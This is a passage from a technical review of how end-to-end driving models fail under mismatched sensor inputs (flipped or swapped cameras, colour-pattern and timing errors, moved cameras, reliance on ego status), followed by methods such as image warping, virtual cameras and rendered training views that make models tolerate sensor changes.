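A mirrored image usually causes an immediate failure. Some cameras, such as those for reversing displays, can flip the picture, and one wrong setting may apply this to a driving camera. If the car is left of the centre of its lane, it then appears to be on the right, and the policy steers further left. In the earlier calculation of the car's sideways offset x, the correction changes sign:

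next x = (1 + k) · x + b

With a correction of k = 0.1 and a push of b = 2 cm at each step, the car is about 2 m from the centre after 25 steps. A better policy has a larger k, so it leaves the lane sooner.

A detector's score might not reveal that its input images are mirrored. Several of the detectors that Ceccarelli and Secci tested were trained on randomly flipped images, a common way to get more variety from the same recordings. Such a detector finds cars in a mirrored image about as well as in a normal one, but places them on the wrong side.

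Swapping the left and right side cameras is harder to notice than mirroring the front one. The front view is still correct, so the car can follow its lane for hours. The mistake becomes dangerous when the policy changes lanes, because a car overtaking on the left appears in the input meant for the right camera.

Computers can also store the three channels either as three complete pictures, one after another, or with the three values of each pixel together. Confusing the two scrambles the image. A shape check catches this error unless a programmer has forced the data into the expected shape. Dakkak and colleagues left the error out of their table of results because accuracy was, as they expected, very low. It is one of the safer mistakes because a model that performs so badly is unlikely to be used on the road.

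### Frame rate and delay

Models that combine several frames depend on a certain time between them. The openpilot policy released in 2026 takes five frames per second. If such a model received ten per second, everything would appear to move half as far between frames. A car 30 m ahead, closing at 10 m/s, would seem to be closing at 5 m/s, and a collision three seconds away would seem six seconds away. A person checking the frames one at a time would find nothing wrong.

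Late images cause errors in both perceived distance and steering. At 30 m/s, a car travels 3 m in a tenth of a second, so an image that old shows stationary objects ahead 3 m further away than they are. If a policy corrects 30% of its sideways offset at every step, fresh images bring the car smoothly back to the centre. If the images are five steps old, the corrections continue after the car has crossed the centre, and it swings from side to side in growing arcs. With the same delay, a policy that corrects only 10% per step still settles. Open-loop tests do not detect this effect on steering.

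### Raw sensor patterns and lidar intensity

Some models read raw values from the sensor, so their input depends on the sensor's colour filter pattern. The usual pattern, RGGB, has one red, two green and one blue filter in each block of four. Many car cameras use RCCB, which replaces the green filters with clear ones to collect more light.

Imatest's *Detecting traffic lights with RCCB sensors* (2022) reports that RCCB sensors separate colours less well, and describes an image in which red and yellow traffic lights looked the same because the red channel had reached its maximum value. A step meant to imitate normal RGB colours may have caused this. NVIDIA's sample program for classifying traffic lights avoids some of this uncertainty by listing only two camera types for live input, both RCCB.

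If software reads an RCCB frame as RGGB, it treats the clear cells as green. Those cells collect light of all colours, so the whole picture turns strongly green, which a person would notice immediately. A smaller error with raw frames can swap red and blue. Cutting one row and one column off the edge of an RGGB frame leaves a frame that starts with a blue cell, and software that still reads the first cell as red then swaps the two colours in the finished picture.

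Ceccarelli and Secci simulated a camera that outputs the unprocessed colour mosaic. The four single-camera detectors scored zero, and one of the two-camera detectors crashed. The other still scored 89% at finding cars in the image, but its score for locating them in space fell from about 58% to 43%. The altered images were also larger than normal, which contributed to the failures, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the colour pattern.

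Carmakers change camera modules between models and years, so they regularly face this problem with existing training data. Kian, Brooks-Lehnert and Hirakawa (2025), in *Cross-Camera Module Training of Raw Sensor Data-Based Automotive Machine Vision*, used a network trained on one type of sensor to teach a second network for another type, without labelling the new images by hand. When both detectors found 90% of the objects, the raw-data detector reported fewer false detections than a detector for ordinary RGB images. This shows that a change of pattern need not reduce accuracy if developers train for it, but the study did not measure how an unprepared model performs.

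Lidar data can have a similar mismatch. Most lidars report each point's position and an intensity, which depends on how strongly the surface reflects the laser. One lidar may use an intensity scale from 0 to 255 and another a scale from 0 to 1. A model trained on the first scale but given data on the second receives values close to zero everywhere. Cars and kerbs keep their shape in the point cloud, but painted lines are flat and differ from the road only in intensity, so they would almost disappear. The car could still avoid obstacles but lose track of its lane.

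### The same road with a different appearance

Most of the measurements so far come from networks that name or detect objects. In *The Constant Eye*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured complete planning models instead. They used Flux, an image-generation model, to repaint real street scenes in ten styles, including heavy snow, dusk, digital noise and an old photograph. The layout of the road and traffic stays almost the same, so any loss of performance should come from the changed appearance. Their benchmark, navdream, has 2,304 scenes, each with three camera views.

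The table gives each model's planning score out of 100 on the original images, and the percentage of that score it lost on five of the repainted styles. The score covers collisions, leaving the road, traffic lights, progress and comfort.

| Planner | Original score | Loss, standard training | Loss, trained on five other styles | Loss, fixed DINOv3 network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | 84.5 | 10.1% | 3.8% | 1.0% |
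| DiffusionDrive | 87.3 | 7.9% | 5.3% | 0.7% |
| GTRS-Dense | 87.9 | 5.8% | 3.1% | 0.7% |

DINOv3 is a large network pretrained on general images. In the last column, it replaces the part of the planner that processes images, and its weights stay fixed while the rest of the planner trains. Fixing them appears to be important, because with a smaller version of DINOv3, LTF lost 2.2% when the weights were fixed and 7.5% when they were trained. Training on ordinary driving data seems to make a network depend on details of appearance that it would otherwise ignore.

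The planners lost points in different ways. LTF stayed within the drivable area in 87.5% of scenes, down from 92.4%. GTRS-Dense mostly stayed on the road but made less progress, and in one repainted scene it planned to stay almost still.

LTF's score for obeying traffic lights fell only from 99.6 to 99.5 when the scenes were repainted. This is weak evidence that it would obey them with swapped channels, because the repainting was meant to preserve the meaning of each scene, including the state of its lights, whereas a channel swap turns a red light blue.

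## Why some models still drive with the wrong input

Some models lost surprisingly little performance when their cameras moved. With the camera 1 m further forward, TCP drove almost as well as before in CARLA, and VAD's L2 error on nuScenes hardly changed. There are at least four possible explanations. The image may still show everything the model needs. The car may correct its steering so often that the error never grows. The model may have learned from varied training images to ignore such differences. Or the model may hardly use its cameras.

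More than one of these explanations can apply to the same model, but they are worth separating because they lead to different expectations about the next fault. For example, a model that drives normally with a moved camera because it doesn't use any of its cameras will also fail to respond to a stopped lorry.

### The image still shows the road

White lane lines look almost the same when the red and blue channels are swapped, and a camera moved 1 m forward on a flat road still shows every sideways position correctly. A policy that mainly follows lane lines may therefore still be able to drive with either error.

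TCP is probably the clearest case. Its driving score collapsed when Cho and colleagues pitched the camera by 10 degrees or lowered it, so the model clearly depends on its camera. They had not retrained it to cope with moved cameras. Yet its score fell only a little when they moved the camera forward, most likely because the image still showed the road well enough, perhaps with some help from steering corrections.

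A model may not act on information in the image. Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, tested Alpamayo-1.5, an NVIDIA model that writes out its reasoning before it plans a path. They built pairs of simulated scenes that differed only in whether a stationary obstacle stood in the car's lane. A simple classifier could tell from the model's internal features which scenes had the obstacle, with a score of 0.998, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Yet in every scene with the obstacle 8 to 12 m away, the model planned paths into it.

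The cameras in that experiment were set up correctly, so an engineer who can still see the lanes and cars in a colour-swapped image has learned little about whether the plan will respond to them.

### Steering keeps correcting the error

The earlier calculation of lane drift pushed the car sideways by a fixed amount at every step. A yaw error acts through the car's apparent heading instead. Let e be the car's offset from the lane centre in metres and ψ its heading relative to the lane in radians, both positive to the left. If the camera's yaw error is b, the policy reads the heading as ψ + b. Suppose that it steers by the rule

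path curvature = −k₁e − k₂(ψ + b)

Curvature is one divided by the radius of the turn. The number k₁ sets how strongly the policy reacts to its offset, and k₂ how strongly it reacts to its heading.

Say that the car is driving straight along the centre of a straight road, but the yaw error makes it seem to point left. The policy steers right, and the car drifts to the right of the centre. The offset then makes the policy steer left. The drift ends when the two reactions cancel, with the car parallel to the lane (ψ = 0) and no longer turning (curvature = 0). That gives

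e = −k₂b / k₁

With k₁ = 0.02 and k₂ = 0.25, a yaw error of two degrees (0.035 radians) puts the car 0.44 m from the centre of the lane, and an error of five degrees puts it 1.1 m off. When centred in a 3.5 m lane, a car 1.9 m wide has 0.8 m to spare on each side. At two degrees it stays in the lane but oddly close to one side, and beyond about 3.7 degrees it crosses the line.

The ratio k₂/k₁ is a distance, 12.5 m in this example, and the car's final offset equals the sideways error in the position of a road point that far ahead. A policy that reacts to the lane further ahead therefore ends up further from the centre. If the ratio were 30 m, two degrees of yaw would put the car about 1.05 m from the centre.

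A height error changes the strength of the correction instead. Raising the camera from 1.5 m to 2.5 m multiplies every apparent distance by 0.6 but leaves directions correct, so the rule becomes

path curvature = −0.6k₁e − k₂ψ

The car still settles in the centre, because an offset of zero remains zero after the multiplication, but it takes longer to get there. A car that starts 1 m off centre and parallel to the lane needs 24 m of road to come within 10 cm of the centre with the camera at the correct height, and 42 m with the raised camera. If someone lowers the camera to 1 m, the factor is 1.5 and the car needs 16 m, but it overshoots the centre by about 4 cm. The stronger correction also leaves less margin for delays between camera and steering.

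Feedback helps less with the distance to other cars. Suppose the policy keeps a gap to the car in front that looks like 30 m. The real gap is 50 m with the raised camera and 20 m with the lowered one. The policy holds this wrong gap as steadily as it would hold the right one, and an emergency stop leaves little time for corrections.

All this assumes that the policy has learned to correct its position, and many policies have not. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* reports that a policy trained purely by imitation does not recover from its own mistakes and slowly drifts from its intended path. In the formula, such a policy has a k₁ close to zero, so even a small yaw error eventually takes the car out of its lane. comma.ai addresses this with closed-loop training in simulation.

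comma.ai's older simulator warped recorded images to show the road from a shifted position, and a policy was trained on them. Some of the flaws this introduced grew with the size of the shift, and the policy learned to use them to predict the right action. Those flaws are absent on a real road, so a policy that relies on them would lose part of its ability to recover from such shifts.

*DriveMLP* (2026) gives examples of the same contrast. When the researchers added noise, a planner trained on recordings drifted from the human's path and in one case missed a turn. Their own planner, trained in closed loop, stayed close to the path. These are a few selected examples, but they agree with comma.ai's experience.

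### Training already included similar changes

Developers often alter training images at random to make a model less sensitive to those changes. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2022) did this with 21 types of network in *Are All Vision Models Created Equal?* They used about five hours of real driving, trained on the summer and winter recordings, and randomly varied brightness, saturation, hue and contrast curve. They also added examples of a car pointing the wrong way and recovering.

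Each network then steered a car at constant speed in a simulator made from real recordings, with 200 runs per condition. The car never left the road in the 8,400 runs through new summer and winter scenes. It left the road in 12% to 36% of runs in spring, which was missing from the training data, and in 16% to 67% of runs at night.

Random colour changes evidently did not prepare the networks for every change in appearance. For example, darkening a daytime picture does not reproduce a road lit by headlights. The study also can't show how much the colour changes helped in summer and winter, because all 21 networks trained with them. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without the changes. Cho and colleagues made such a comparison for camera position and found that training with rendered views cut the model's average error with moved cameras from 0.90 to 0.79 m.

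A model may have had varied training without its user knowing. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (Tang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) mentions that VAD's standard training includes "photometric distortion" (random changes to the colours and brightness of the images). This could help VAD with a colour fault. The training is unlikely to explain VAD's steady L2 error with moved cameras, because the only geometric change the paper lists is scaling by a fixed factor, which adds no variety.

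### The model hardly uses its cameras

Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) introduced AD-MLP in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* to question how researchers score driving models. The network receives ego status and the car's past path, but no camera images. Its average L2 error on nuScenes was about 20% lower than that of models that use sensors.

A model can be unaffected by moved cameras and still drive badly. AD-MLP takes no images as input, so moving the cameras changes neither its L2 error of 0.29 m nor its low driving score in CARLA.

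Li and colleagues objected that the past path comes from a human driver, so they built a version without it. It received only speed, acceleration, yaw angle and a driving command such as "turn left". Its error was 0.35 m, compared with 0.37 m for the best version of VAD, which used six cameras and ego status. Even a rule that keeps the car going straight at its current speed had an error of only 0.83 m. Errors this low are possible because 73.9% of nuScenes is straight driving.

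They then changed that VAD version's inputs one at a time. The road-edge column gives the percentage of planned paths that hit the edge of the road, and the detection score runs from 0 to 100.

| Input | L2 error | Collision rate | Road-edge rate | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% | 45.5 |
| Simulated snow | 0.45 m | 0.32% | 2.82% | 36.1 |
| Simulated rain | 0.45 m | 0.29% | 2.89% | 29.1 |
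| Blank images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% | 0.0 |
| Speed halved | 3.19 m | 1.71% | 2.83% | 45.5 |
| Speed set to zero | 6.16 m | 7.98% | 1.23% | 45.5 |

With blank images, VAD detected nothing, yet its L2 error rose by only 9 cm. The collision rate rose by nearly two thirds and the road-edge rate by half, so the images did make some difference. They probably mattered in a small share of frames, too few to change the average L2 error much. The low road-edge rate at zero speed is misleading, because the model planned to stay almost where it was.

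Li and colleagues conclude that ego status dominates VAD's plans. The blank images are better evidence for this than the altered speeds. Any sensible planner uses the car's speed, since a car at 20 m/s travels 30 m farther in three seconds than a car at 10 m/s. A planner could therefore react strongly to a false speed and still make good use of its cameras, but a planner that makes good use of its cameras would not react weakly to blank images.

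The moved-camera tests appear to use a different version of VAD, with a normal error of 0.72 m. This version receives ego status when it builds its ground grid but not again when it plans. When Li and colleagues removed ego status from the grid as well, the error rose to 1.25 m. Ego status may therefore explain much of why VAD's L2 error stayed steady with moved cameras, though nobody seems to have tested this version with blank images.

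### A camera model listed as camera-free

Published tables can be wrong about which inputs a model uses. Hashimoto and colleagues mark both AD-MLP and BEV-Planner as using only ego status. But BEV-Planner's L2 error and collision rate change when the cameras move, so it must also use camera images.

The mistake seems to come from copying a table by Cho and colleagues, where the same asterisk means only that a model uses ego status. But the BEV-Planner they tested may not have used it. Li and colleagues, who designed BEV-Planner, describe a model that builds a view of the road from camera images, and their plain version uses no ego status. That version scores 0.55 m, the same as in the moved-camera test, while their versions with ego status score 0.46 and 0.35 m. Cho and colleagues may have trained their own variant, but the matching score suggests that they tested the plain one.

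If so, something other than ego status must explain BEV-Planner's small changes in L2 error. The model receives features from four earlier moments, so it can estimate the car's motion from the images, and a moved camera still shows that motion.

### Do newer models still rely on ego status?

Tang and colleagues repeated the false-speed test in 2025 and extended it to closed-loop driving in CARLA. They attribute VAD's dependence on ego status to its design, which mixes ego status with the camera features at an early stage. Their own model, AdaptiveAD, makes one plan from the cameras and a second that relies mainly on ego status, then combines the two. With the speed input set to zero, VAD's driving score fell 67%, from 44.4 to 14.6. AdaptiveAD was only slightly less dependent, and its score fell 60%, from 49.5 to 19.9.

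Many recent driving models, called vision-language-action models, build on large language models that also take images. He, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested one of them, Impromptu-VLA, in *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* The model receives a front camera image and text describing the car's current state and its last three seconds of movement. They altered the images and measured the model's L2 error on nuScenes, then its safety score in NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop simulator of dangerous situations.

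| Image | L2 error | Safety score | Scenarios with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.311 m | 1.555 | 76.6% |
| Random noise | 0.323 m | 1.471 | 73.7% |
| None | 0.333 m | 1.328 | 79.3% |
| Detail reduced by 90% | 0.319 m | 1.066 | 85.0% |

Removing the image raised the L2 error by 7.1% and cut the safety score by 14.6%. In one scenario, the car slowed for a stationary vehicle when it had the image but kept driving towards the vehicle when the image was removed.

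The picture with reduced detail did more harm in closed loop than no picture, although it gave a lower L2 error. The model may have still acted on what the picture seemed to show. An image from a moved camera could mislead a model in the same way. But the evidence is thin, because this model crashed in most scenarios even with normal images. In one test, cutting up its internal picture and rearranging the blocks raised the safety score by 8%, which He and colleagues suspect came from more cautious driving.

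A model can also depend on its cameras for steering but not for speed. Cercola and colleagues removed one input at a time from Alpamayo-1.5 on 120 real recordings. Removing the history of the car's own motion changed the planned distance along the road roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. The difference was much smaller for sideways movement. With a camera fault, such a model might keep its lane poorly while its speed looked normal.

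In other recent results, the cameras matter more. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) masked the inputs of Alpamayo-1.5 in turn and found that images and the car's motion history both affect the path, while the written reasoning has almost no effect. In *GWMDriveVLA* (2026), a driving model trained without ego status scored only 0.6 points lower than the standard version, which scored 86.8.

These findings can be reconciled because they come from different tests. Training a model without ego status tests whether it needs that input, while removing the input from a trained model tests whether it relies on it. A network may well learn to extrapolate from the car's speed because that is easy, even if it could have learned to drive from the images.

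The effect of ego status also seems to depend on how the planner is trained. In *DriveMLP*, one imitation-trained planner scored 61.3 without ego status and 54.8 with it, while the planner trained in closed loop improved from 78.8 to 90.4 when it received ego status. In closed loop, a planner that just continues its present motion soon runs into problems, so that shortcut is less useful.

### Tests that tell the explanations apart

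The table shows the result each explanation predicts if it is the only reason a model copes with a mismatch. Results from real models will often fall between these.

| Test | Image still shows the road | Steering corrects the error | Varied training | Cameras hardly used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank images | Plans fail | Plans fail | Plans fail | Plans barely change |
| Mismatched images, one frame at a time | Small error | Clear steering error | Small error | Small error |
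| Same model trained without variation | Still copes | Still copes | Copes much worse | Still copes |
| Stopped car ahead, correct images | Brakes | Brakes | Brakes | May drive on |
| Red light, swapped colours | May drive on | May drive on | May stop, if it learned the lamp's position | May drive on |

Blank images are the easiest test, but a black picture is unlike anything in the training data, so a model could fail for that reason alone. Images from other scenes avoid this problem because each one is an ordinary street picture. *VITAL* (2026) used them to test a small network that predicted plans from ego status, navigation and image features. The network's planning score was 79.4 with matching images and 52.3 with shuffled ones. *VITAL* shuffled the training images too, so the difference measures what a matching image adds, without the extra harm of giving mismatched images to a model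 trained on matching ones.

Shuffling or repeating the frames of one recording tests whether a model uses motion in the images. Cercola and colleagues did this with VaVAM, a model that plans from video without ego status. When they gave it the same frame over and over, none of its paths ran into the obstacle, but only because the paths had become too short to reach it. VaVAM apparently estimated the car's speed from the video, and the repeated frame made that estimate close to zero.

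*Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that open-loop tests can't measure recovery, so closed-loop runs are needed to identify feedback. A tester could first measure the steering error on recorded frames with a yawed camera, then let the car drive. If feedback is correcting the car's path, the car should settle at a steady offset that doubles when the yaw error doubles and changes sides when the yaw changes sign. A model that ignores its camera should not show this pattern.

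Testing with altered ego status is also more informative in closed loop. On nuScenes, VAD's L2 error was about the same whether Tang and colleagues halved its speed input (3.05 m) or raised it by half (3.22 m). In CARLA, halving the input lowered the driving score only from 44.4 to 41.2, but raising it by half lowered the score to 22.8. Driving too slowly may leave more time for corrections. But it isn't always safe. *DriveE2E* (2025) shows a simulated case in which VAD accelerated too slowly and collided with a vehicle behind it.

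The most useful scenes for testing a colour fault are those where colour decides what the car should do, such as a red light with no other traffic, where the model can't copy the car in front. The tester should run the scene with correct colours first. If the car drives through the red light in that run, doing the same with swapped colours is not evidence that the swap had an effect. If the car stops with both correct and swapped colours, turning the traffic light's housing upside down could show whether the model was using the position of the lamp.

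None of these tests should rely on L2 error alone, because a model can base its plans on irrelevant parts of the camera images without this showing in the average error. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined what SparseDrive's plans depend on by removing individual road users from the model's internal list. In some frames, removing an object that could not physically affect the car changed the plan as much as removing a relevant one. Yet removing all such irrelevant objects changed the usual open-loop scores by less than 0.1 m.

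### Faults that wait for a rare scene

A car that veers off as soon as it starts will probably be in a workshop the same day, but the same fault may remain for months in a car that drives well on most roads, until that car meets a scene where the model needs the damaged information.

Cercola and colleagues' results illustrate how well ordinary recordings can hide a serious weakness. In 273 real moments when a stationary object was near the car's path, usually a vehicle parked at the kerb, only 2.5% of Alpamayo-1.5's planned paths ran into it. In their simulated scenes with an obstacle blocking the lane, 58.1% hit the obstacle. Human drivers rarely approach a blocked lane at speed, so recordings of them contain few such moments, and nuScenes has only a handful.

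The researchers also let the model drive in reconstructed streets where the car in front stopped. It had to brake to avoid a crash in 24 scenes, and it hit the stopped car in 13 of them. It avoided every crash when the researchers fed the obstacle's exact position into the step that generates the path, so it was capable of braking in time. These failures happened with correct images. If a moved camera made the same model slower to react to obstacles, ordinary recordings could fail to reveal the problem in the same way.

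A short test drive can also miss a mismatched input. Suppose a car's colour channels are swapped, and a scene where this matters comes up at random about once every 1,000 km. A 100 km test drive would miss such scenes nine times out of ten. The tester would have to drive about 3,000 km for a 95% chance of meeting at least one.

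## Designing models to tolerate a change of sensors

Carmakers sell many different vehicles, and few want to collect new training data for each one. If developers know in advance that a driving policy will run on several vehicles, they can transform every car's images into one standard view or train the policy on images from many camera positions. Some developers have no training data from the new car. Hashimoto and colleagues designed their model for that case, but it performed badly when the cameras were moved forward, with an error of 6.61 m.

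### Warping each picture to one standard view

PilotNet was a lane-keeping network that NVIDIA developed between 2015 and 2020. Bojarski and colleagues describe how software prepared each image. The software first removed the lens's distortion, so that the picture looked as if an ideal pinhole camera had taken it. It then warped the picture to match the view from a standard camera position, 1.47 m above the rear axle and 1.77 m in front of it, where most of NVIDIA's recording cars had their camera. Finally, it cropped the result to a field of view 53 degrees wide and shrank it to 209 by 65 pixels.

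Software can produce such a warp by working backwards from the standard view. For each pixel below the horizon, it calculates which point on a flat road the standard camera would see there. It then calculates where that point appears in the real camera's image and copies the colour from there.

The van in the earlier example has a camera 2.5 m above the road with a focal length of 1000 pixels, and its model was trained with the camera at 1.5 m. A point on the road Z metres away appears 2500/Z pixels below the horizon in the van's image, but would appear 1500/Z pixels below it from the training height. The warp therefore squeezes everything below the horizon to 60% of its height. The tyres of a car 30 m away move from 83 pixels below the horizon to 50, which is correct.

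The warp distorts the rest of the car. If the car is 1.5 m tall, its roof is 33 pixels below the horizon in the van's picture, and the warp moves it to 20 pixels below. A real camera at 1.5 m would show the roof on the horizon. The warped car is in the right place but 30 pixels tall instead of 50, as a 0.9 m tall car would be.

These errors shrink with distance. When the warp corrects a 20 cm sideways shift, a lamp post that rises above the horizon leans by 40 pixels in the warped image if it is 5 m away, but by 2 pixels if it is 100 m away.

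Close to the car, the real camera may also miss part of the road that the standard camera would see. Bojarski and colleagues consider this loss small beyond a few metres. Their crop also removes the nearest stretch of road, where the warp is least reliable, from the network's input. The bottom edge of the crop shows a strip of ground 7.6 m wide, which at a 53-degree field of view is about 7.6 m ahead of the camera.

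Warping the image as if the road were flat suits lane keeping, which depends mainly on the road surface. However, the warp distorts lorries and pedestrians, which is a problem for a policy that also has to brake for them.

The distortions caused a subtler problem in training. NVIDIA used the same kind of warp in its training images of drifting cars and in a simulator built from recorded drives. In mid-2019, the network's simulator scores kept rising while its driving on real roads became less stable. The network had learned to work out the car's offset from the distortions instead of from the road, much as comma.ai's policy did with the company's older simulator.

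To measure this, the engineers recorded the same parkway twice, once with the driver near the left edge of the lane and once near the right. A network should steer to the centre in both simulations, but one that relies on the distortions follows the human driver to either side. On a scale where 100% means copying the human's offset completely, networks often scored above 50%. The score fell below 5% when the engineers trained networks on hand-marked lane centres instead of human drivers' paths.

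A warp for a new mounting position is less likely to cause this problem. It applies the same correction in every frame, so the model can't use the distortion to infer where the car is in its lane.

### One set of virtual cameras for every car

Most newer policies use several cameras, and the number varies by vehicle. UniDrive, by Li and colleagues, replaces PilotNet's single standard view with a fixed set of virtual cameras around the car. The network always receives the virtual images, whatever cameras the car has.

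UniDrive also treats tall objects differently. For each pixel of a virtual image, it calculates where the line of sight would meet a flat road. If that point is closer than a chosen distance, it treats the pixel as road. Otherwise, it treats the pixel as a point on an upright, roughly cylindrical wall at that distance. It then finds the same point in the real images and blends the colours if more than one camera sees it. The wall gives only a rough estimate of distance, but it is better than treating a building 40 m away as infinitely far off.

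A search program chooses where to put the virtual cameras by trying many arrangements. It favours those with the smallest error in the directions of objects' corners, added up over all the real camera sets that will share the model. Developers therefore have to know those camera sets in advance. Placing all the virtual cameras at the centre of the roof also helped, but worked well for some cars and poorly for others.

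Li and colleagues tested UniDrive in CARLA by driving the same routes with different cameras. They trained the detector BEVFusion-C on the nuScenes arrangement of five 70-degree cameras and one 110-degree camera, then tested it on other arrangements without further training. They scored it by mean average precision, out of 100.

| Cameras in the test | Plain detector | With UniDrive |
|---|---|---|
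| Same as in training | 63.9 | 68.8 |
| Six of 70° | 67.5 | 68.4 |
| Six of 60° | 9.2 | 63.1 |
| Four of 95° | 4.9 | 60.1 |
| Eight of 50° | 0.5 | 58.9 |

The plain detector performed well with six 70-degree cameras, whose lenses are nearly the same as those used in the training set. It became almost useless when all the lenses changed, and UniDrive recovered most of the lost performance.

UniDrive also helped with changes in camera height. Li and colleagues trained both versions with cameras at 1.6 m and tested them at heights from 1.4 to 2.5 m. The plain detector lost more than 10 points, while the version with UniDrive lost 3.

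UniDrive helped much less when the lenses stayed the same and only the cameras' positions and directions changed. With six 80-degree cameras in a new arrangement, it scored 64.5, against 63.2 for the plain detector. UniDrive can also reduce accuracy on the original cameras, as it did for two of the four camera sets used in training. In the 80-degree test, it scored 63.1 on the cameras it had trained with, against 69.1 for the plain detector.

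These detection scores come from a simulator. A network can still detect cars that look squashed in the image if it has learned to locate them, but nobody has shown how a driving policy behaves with UniDrive's images.

### Aligning datasets before mixing them

Training on several public datasets to get varied cameras can fail badly if nobody corrects for the differences between them. In *Cross-Dataset Sensor Alignment* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a detector trained on the Argoverse 2 dataset scored 17.4 on Waymo's images. Adding nuScenes to its training data lowered that score to 5.2.

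The researchers suspected that detectors transfer poorly between datasets because of differences in focal length. KITTI and KITTI-360 are a good test of this because both come from the same city but have focal lengths of 707 and 552 pixels. A detector trained on KITTI-360 scored 3.2 on KITTI. After the researchers resized all images to one focal length, it scored 34.6, slightly more than a detector trained on KITTI's own small set of images.

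A second step deals with cameras mounted further forward or back. The size of an object in a picture depends on its distance from the camera, but the detector works with distances from the car's origin. Zheng and colleagues therefore adjusted the size of the image patch that the detector examines according to the distance from the camera. When they shifted the cameras at random by up to 2 m, the unmodified detector's score fell from 36.3 to 26.9, while the modified detector's score fell from 36.9 to 34.9.

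The third step moves the coordinate origin. Some datasets measure positions from the ground below the rear axle and others from a lidar on the roof, so the same parked car can be at a height of zero in one and well below zero in another. Putting every origin on the ground made no significant difference, but searching for the height and forward position that gave the best score on each dataset did help.

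The table gives the average scores of the same type of detector, using front cameras only.

| Alignment | Trained on nuScenes, tested on the other five | Trained and tested on all six |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 46.7 |
| Same focal length | 23.0 | 55.0 |
| All three steps | 30.2 | 57.4 |

Most of the gain came from resizing, which is the easiest step to apply to a new car because it needs only the focal length. The search for the best origin appears to need labelled images from the new car, so the last row does not strictly measure zero-shot transfer.

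The method also worked much less well with BEVDet, another type of detector. Trained on nuScenes, BEVDet averaged 0.1 on the other datasets without alignment and 4.6 with it. The researchers could not test rotation, the change that does the most damage in the flat-road calculation, because camera angles vary too little across the six datasets.

### Rendering new viewpoints during training

A warp is meant to make a new camera's images resemble those the model was trained on. VR-Drive, the model by Cho and colleagues that kept its errors low in the moved-camera tests, instead trains on additional camera viewpoints. Its recordings come from a single camera arrangement, and it generates the other viewpoints during training.

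For each training frame, a network estimates the depth of every pixel and turns the scene into a cloud of soft, coloured 3D blobs, which it can then render from a randomly chosen camera position. This takes one pass through the network, so it is fast enough to repeat throughout training. The driving model plans sometimes from the original images and sometimes from the rendered ones. The rendered images need no new labels because the human driver's path is the same from any viewpoint.

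Cho and colleagues added two techniques to limit the harm from flaws in the rendered images. The first is a memory that keeps the features of objects from recent frames, seen from different viewpoints, and combines them with the current ones. This encourages the network to compute the same features for a car from any camera height. The second is distillation, in which one set of outputs serves as the training target for another. Here, the network learns to match its features from a rendered image to those from the original image at the most confidently detected objects.

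On the five moved-camera tests, the model without any of these additions had an average L2 error of 0.91 m and a collision rate of 0.30%. The complete model reduced these to 0.68 m and 0.11%. Learning to reconstruct scenes barely changed the L2 error until the model also planned from the rendered images. The complete model also had a slightly lower L2 error with unmoved cameras, 0.60 m compared with 0.63 m.

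Part of that gain could be an artefact of the test. The moved views in the nuScenes test are rendered images, and VR-Drive is the only model in the comparison that was trained on rendered images. The CARLA test avoids this problem because the simulator draws the view from the moved camera directly. In that test, the complete model had an average driving score of 88.3 over the five shifts, against 48.3 for the version without the additions. Individual CARLA scores are noisy, but a 40-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

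VR-Drive's training views covered all five shifts used in the test, so it may do worse with a camera outside that range. Cho and colleagues tested this by training the model on narrower and wider ranges.

| Pitch, height and forward shift in training | L2 error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| No rendered views | 0.91 m | 0.30% |
| −5 to 2°, −0.3 to 0.5 m, −0.1 to 0.5 m | 0.82 m | 0.13% |
| −10 to 5°, −0.7 to 1.0 m, −0.2 to 1.0 m | 0.68 m | 0.11% |
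| −15 to 10°, −1.0 to 1.5 m, −0.5 to 1.5 m | 0.68 m | 0.12% |

With the narrow range, every test position was 2 to 2.5 times as far from the original as any training view. Outside its training range, the model kept only about two fifths of the improvement in L2 error but nearly all of the improvement in collision rate, though the collision rates come from very few events. The L2 errors don't support Cho and colleagues' description of the model as consistent across all three ranges.

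The practical answer is to train on a wider range of camera placements than the fleet will need, which had almost no downside in this test. But if a camera moves too far, the renderer has to invent what the camera would see. The ranges also include no yaw, roll, sideways shifts or changes of lens.

### Adding real vehicles to the training data

Recording with several real vehicles avoids rendering. Stelzer and colleagues found in simulation that training on mixed sensor positions recovered much of the lost infraction score. Azevedo, Sabatini and colleagues tried the same idea with real recordings in *Towards Zero-Shot Transfer Across Embodiments For Driving VLAs* (2026). They trained a small vision-language model to plan paths and tested it on datasets recorded with cameras absent from its training data.

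KITScenes LongTail scores a planned path by comparing it with paths that people have rated. On its validation scenes, a model trained on one dataset scored 3.90. Adding two more datasets, each with different cameras, raised the score to 5.13. The second of these had questions and answers about street images but no paths to copy, so a model may benefit from new camera views even without examples of driving. But the new datasets also included new streets, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the streets from that of the cameras.

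Azevedo and colleagues also tested an extra training task, in which the model used its image features to predict a map of the vehicles around the car. Maps from an existing network served as the correct answers. The task raised the score from 3.90 to 4.64 when the model had trained on one dataset, but lowered it from 5.13 to 4.84 when the model had trained on all three. They conclude that a technique tested on a single camera set may lose its advantage once developers add more varied data. The same may be true of VR-Drive, which started from one camera set.

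### What Wayve and Waabi reported

Companies can take this approach much further because they have more data. Wayve, a British company that supplies driving software to carmakers, trains one base model on many vehicles and then specialises it. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, says in Sequoia Capital's interview *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that the training data include recordings from cars with only cameras and from cars that also have radar and lidar.

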